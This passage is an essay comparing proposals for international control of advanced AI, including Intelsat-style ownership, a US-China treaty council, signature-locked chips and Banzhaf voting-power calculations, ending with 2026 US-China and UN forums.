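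The proposal does not specify how the consortium's members would vote. A small country would give up its right to build advanced AI and receive a share of the results, without knowing whether it could stop the consortium from training a dangerous model or cutting off its share. The proposal claims that such countries could "meaningfully influence" AI development, but that depends on the voting rule.

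*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries the market serves badly. The Collaborative would not need a monopoly on advanced AI to do this. One of its models is Gavi, which does something similar with vaccines. Membership could be a reward for accepting limits, for instance on military AI. A neutral coalition with strong AI might also make it less dangerous for any one state to fall behind in a race, and could use that AI to repair security flaws in power grids and other infrastructure.

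A system strong enough to defend a power grid could probably also help to attack one. Ho and colleagues accept that the Collaborative might have to exclude states that seemed likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, and someone would have to decide which states those were. They are unsure whether the Collaborative would be viable. If it bought its AI from leading companies, those companies or their governments could also cut off the supply.

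### Shared ownership

Most scholars who look for a historical model for an international AGI project choose the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a commercial precedent because they think AGI will mostly have commercial uses. They choose Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the first global system of communications satellites.

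Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members' shares roughly followed their expected use of its satellites, and their votes followed their shares. Comsat, the American member, began with 61% of the votes and managed the system, but on important questions it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. A new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that both the United States and its allies did much better than they would have if the Americans had acted alone.

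The United States had a practical reason to share control of Intelsat, since a satellite is of little use for international calls unless other countries build ground stations. It needs allies for AI too, because they make the chips and the chipmaking machines, but once it has the chips it can train a model without its allies. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat during the Cold War and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might also stay out and set up a rival if the United States and its allies founded an AGI project.

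In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill outlines a project founded by a small group of democracies. They would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control of its computing power and model weights. Votes would be allocated by ownership, and the United States would hold 52%. He thinks most of the benefit would come from the project's monopoly on developing AGI and some way to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He is not confident in all the details, and in a forum copy of the note, *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), he describes it as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications.

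In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests leaving AGI to companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the leading developers. Governments would regulate the companies, which would adopt stronger internal controls, and foreign shareholders would get better protection against expropriation. The plan needs no new world organisation, which matters if AGI comes soon, and it gives investors in many countries a reason to want the companies to succeed.

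However, owning shares is a weak form of control. Microsoft received slightly more of OpenAI's shares than the foundation that controls the company. A company's home government could also restrict its exports or take it over, whoever owned it. Bostrom's model could spread the profits of AGI quite widely, though not to people with no savings, who could not buy shares. Power over the technology would stay with managers and one or two governments.

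### How much power a share of the votes gives

A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members of a joint project, A, B and C, hold 51, 30 and 19 votes. Under simple majority rule, A decides everything alone, and B and C cannot affect the outcome even though they hold 49 votes between them.

Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs at least 67 of the 100 votes. Three coalitions can pass it: A with B (81 votes), A with C (70) and all three (100). B and C together have only 49. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. A is essential to all three coalitions, B only to the coalition of A and B, and C only to that of A and C. Of these five cases, A accounts for three and the others for one each, so A has 60% of the power and B and C have 20% each, although B has 11 more votes than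 C.

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | A (51 votes) | B (30 votes) | C (19 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nine-tenths | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters reduces A's power but leaves C with none, because A and C can no longer pass anything without B, and A and B never need C's votes. A small country should therefore calculate how a stricter voting rule would affect its own power before asking for one.

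The index does not show what happens when a vote fails, which matters a great deal for a dangerous technology. If the project needs two-thirds approval to start a large training run, A can block any run with its 51 votes but needs one partner to start one, and B and C can prevent it by both refusing. If the project may instead train whatever it likes until two-thirds vote to stop, A's 51 votes are enough to keep a run going against the wishes of both.

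With 52% of the votes in MacAskill's project, the United States would win any decision that needed only a simple majority. The other members' ability to restrain it would depend on which decisions needed a larger majority, and on whether work stopped during a deadlock.

### A council of two

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put a prohibition, rather than a laboratory, under joint control. Nobody, including the United States and China, would have the forbidden capability, but those two countries would run the system. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Each would therefore have half of the voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, and every other country would have none.

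A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either member could veto it. The Council would appoint the Director-General, could dismiss them, and would fund the body. It could also invite other governments to join its discussions, but they would have no vote.

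Parties outside the Council would have less say over the AI treaty than states without nuclear weapons have over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states cannot amend that treaty without the approval of a majority of all its parties, whereas the Council could amend the AI treaty by itself. Other parties could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would not have to adopt their proposals.

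Any training run large enough to be monitored would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. A Brazilian university would need permission from both governments for a run that might cost 15,000 dollars, but Brazil would have no right to refuse a run in California or Shanghai.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council reflects who leads in AI and can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They expect it to grow, and they leave it to negotiations to settle who joins. In response to the charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments, they argue that if nobody stops the race, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people will control it. They say a halt would allow time to set up better institutions.

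That is a good argument for a halt, but not for having two governments run it for decades. The treaty could end when scientists have solved the main safety problems and there is a globally monitored project to develop superintelligence cautiously. The Council would decide when these conditions had been met, so the United States and China would be in a strong position to set the project's terms.

### Chips that need several signatures

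Joint control might be more durable if the hardware enforced it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block any computation that broke agreed rules. The chips would accept new rules only with digital signatures from the states in charge.

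Aarne and Petrie list several ways to use such chips to preserve a balance of power. States could cap the size of training runs or require whoever builds the best model to share it. Each bloc could also receive a veto over the other's chips in general, or over training runs that go beyond any before them. Aarne and Petrie would not expect states to use the veto often. It would give a lagging state some leverage to slow the leader down or obtain its technology, much as the threat of sabotage might, but with less risk of war.

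Leading states would rather offer a guarantee that requires them to give up less, which Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The leader would keep its advantage but promise not to develop anything that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy weapons that threatened them. A follower that accepted this might later find itself far behind economically and facing inventions that nobody had thought to forbid. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect followers to press for a real balance of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage. They describe both kinds of guarantee as radical and speculative.

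The choice of signatories raises the voting problem again. If new rules need k votes out of n, a state can block them alone only if it has more than n − k votes. If a rule needs 70 votes out of 100, for example, a state needs at least 31 to block it alone. Any major power would probably insist on enough votes for a veto, because otherwise the others could write rules that slowed the particular chips or models it used. Smaller states could share one signature as a bloc.

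A state could also use its veto to shut down other states' chips. To make sure that everyone adopts the latest rules, each version would expire after a few weeks or months, and chips without a valid version would shut down. A state that had secretly learned how to defeat the guard on its own chips could then refuse to sign the next version, and its chips would keep working while everyone else's stopped. Possible remedies are to let a majority extend the old rules until the dispute is over, or to let chips fall back on a restrictive set of rules that always permits some computing.

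If each bloc made its own security processor and every chip carried both, neither bloc would have to trust the other's engineers. The chip would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Countries outside the blocs could trust these chips too, as long as the blocs did not collude. But rivals can cooperate when both want to keep others out, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

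Aarne and Petrie also calculate when two rivals would keep an agreement. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each of them, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. Winning the race is worth V. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first would win a race that did not, neither side gains by breaking it as long as

V(1 − d)w < 1.

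With V = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if w is below about 0.74. If the rivals are equal, quick detection would keep w near one half, so Aarne and Petrie are fairly optimistic.

The model treats the two sides as equal, and the result changes if they are not. Suppose that the leader would win 85% of the time after breaking the agreement, and the follower 40%. The left-hand side is then about 1.15 for the leader, which would break the agreement, and 0.54 for the follower, which would keep it. If the leader believed racing was dangerous enough to put d above one third, it would keep the agreement even if it were certain to beat its rival.

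### A coalition that leads first and shares later

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should take the lead in AI before sharing its benefits. The coalition would scale up AI quickly, protect its supply chain and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace.

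That month the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the idea in an essay called *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark thinks nobody knows how to control AI that is much smarter than people, so the United States and China would both lose, whichever of them built it first. He calls this a suicide race, unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He argues that each country should stop its own companies from building AI they cannot control, which would be in its own interest even without a treaty. The two should then persuade other countries to do the same. Both could still develop AI as a tool for medicine, science and industry.

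Tegmark's criticism is decisive if he is right about control. Even if he is wrong, the coalition faces Fearon's problem. A promise to share power after becoming invincible is hard to believe, and a rival who doubts it has a reason to act first. Amodei's best reply is that an autocracy might otherwise gain the same superiority and offer others nothing. Democracies also have elections and courts that could hold a government to its promise, though foreigners cannot vote.

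### Whether a joint monopoly would be the new hegemon

The table compares the designs. Its last column is a judgement about who would be best placed to take over each one.

| Design | Who decides | Who gets access | Who could seize control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states, by a rule not yet written | All members get the products; few see the research | The host country or senior staff |
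| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies in partnership | Members and countries the market serves badly | The companies that supply the models |
| Intelsat for AGI | Founding democracies, by share of ownership | Founders first, then countries that cooperate | The United States |
| Open Global Investment | Company boards, under national law | Customers; shareholders get the profits | Managers or the home government |
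| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China | Everyone keeps existing AI; nobody may build much stronger systems | Either of the two, by using its own chips |
| Chips with shared rules | States whose signatures the chips require | Owners of chips, within the rules | A state that secretly defeats the guard |
| Coalition of democracies | Its governments, above all the American one | Countries that support the coalition | The United States |

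A joint project with a monopoly would itself hold the world's strongest AI capability, and nobody outside it could resist it. In Pettit's terms, it would dominate everyone who had no say in it, however well it treated them. A group that captured the project from within, as in an AI-enabled coup, would face no rival with comparable AI. Supporters of joint control have four replies to this objection.

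Governments could divide custody of the model. Cryptographers know how to split a secret among five holders so that any three can reconstruct it and any two learn nothing. If a would-be dictator had a 10% chance of corrupting each holder, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting at least three would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Real governments are less independent, since one powerful ally can put pressure on several at once. Whoever controls the building where the model runs may also be able to copy it once the holders have reconstructed it.

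Vetoes prevent any one member from using the project against the others, but they do not help countries without a veto. Members can also misuse vetoes to protect a dangerous training run or extort concessions.

A right to leave would limit how badly a project could treat its members, if they could take something useful with them. But the draft treaty requires a departing state to give up its large clusters of chips, because a state that left with its hardware could restart the race. A right to leave also favours stronger members. If the United States left an Intelsat for AGI, it would still have most of the engineers and data centres, while a small member would get little back except its money.

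The fourth reply is to give several parties their own copies, so that nobody could cut them off. But each copy is another target for thieves, and its holder could remove the safeguards. Aarne and Petrie suggest reducing these risks by giving a country a model that runs only on its secure chips. The country could use the model in private but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the developer could not take the model back. If engineers could make the chips secure enough, this would protect smaller countries better than a minority vote in someone else's project.

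Whether a joint monopoly would be an improvement depends on what would happen without one. If the race would end with a single company or government in control, even a council of two rivals would be safer, since each could stop the other. But if several developers would stay within months of each other, with downloadable models close behind, a joint monopoly would concentrate power that is now fairly widely spread. The measured gaps between models currently fit the second case better, but we could infer little from them if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

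### The negotiating forums of late 2026

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government calls the latter an AI dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The draft treaty would put both of them on its Council, but a channel for reporting incidents does not commit either to let the other approve its training runs.

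Four days after that announcement, President Trump and the heads of six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes it as a voluntary agreement by the companies to strengthen their internal controls and accept outside auditors (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No other country is a party to it.

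Every country has a seat at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two of the experts may have the same nationality. The panel reports each year on the risks and opportunities of AI, but it may not prescribe policies. Neither body covers military AI. A government such as Kenya's can use the Dialogue to question what the leading states are doing, and can cite the panel's findings, but it has no vote on what those states build.
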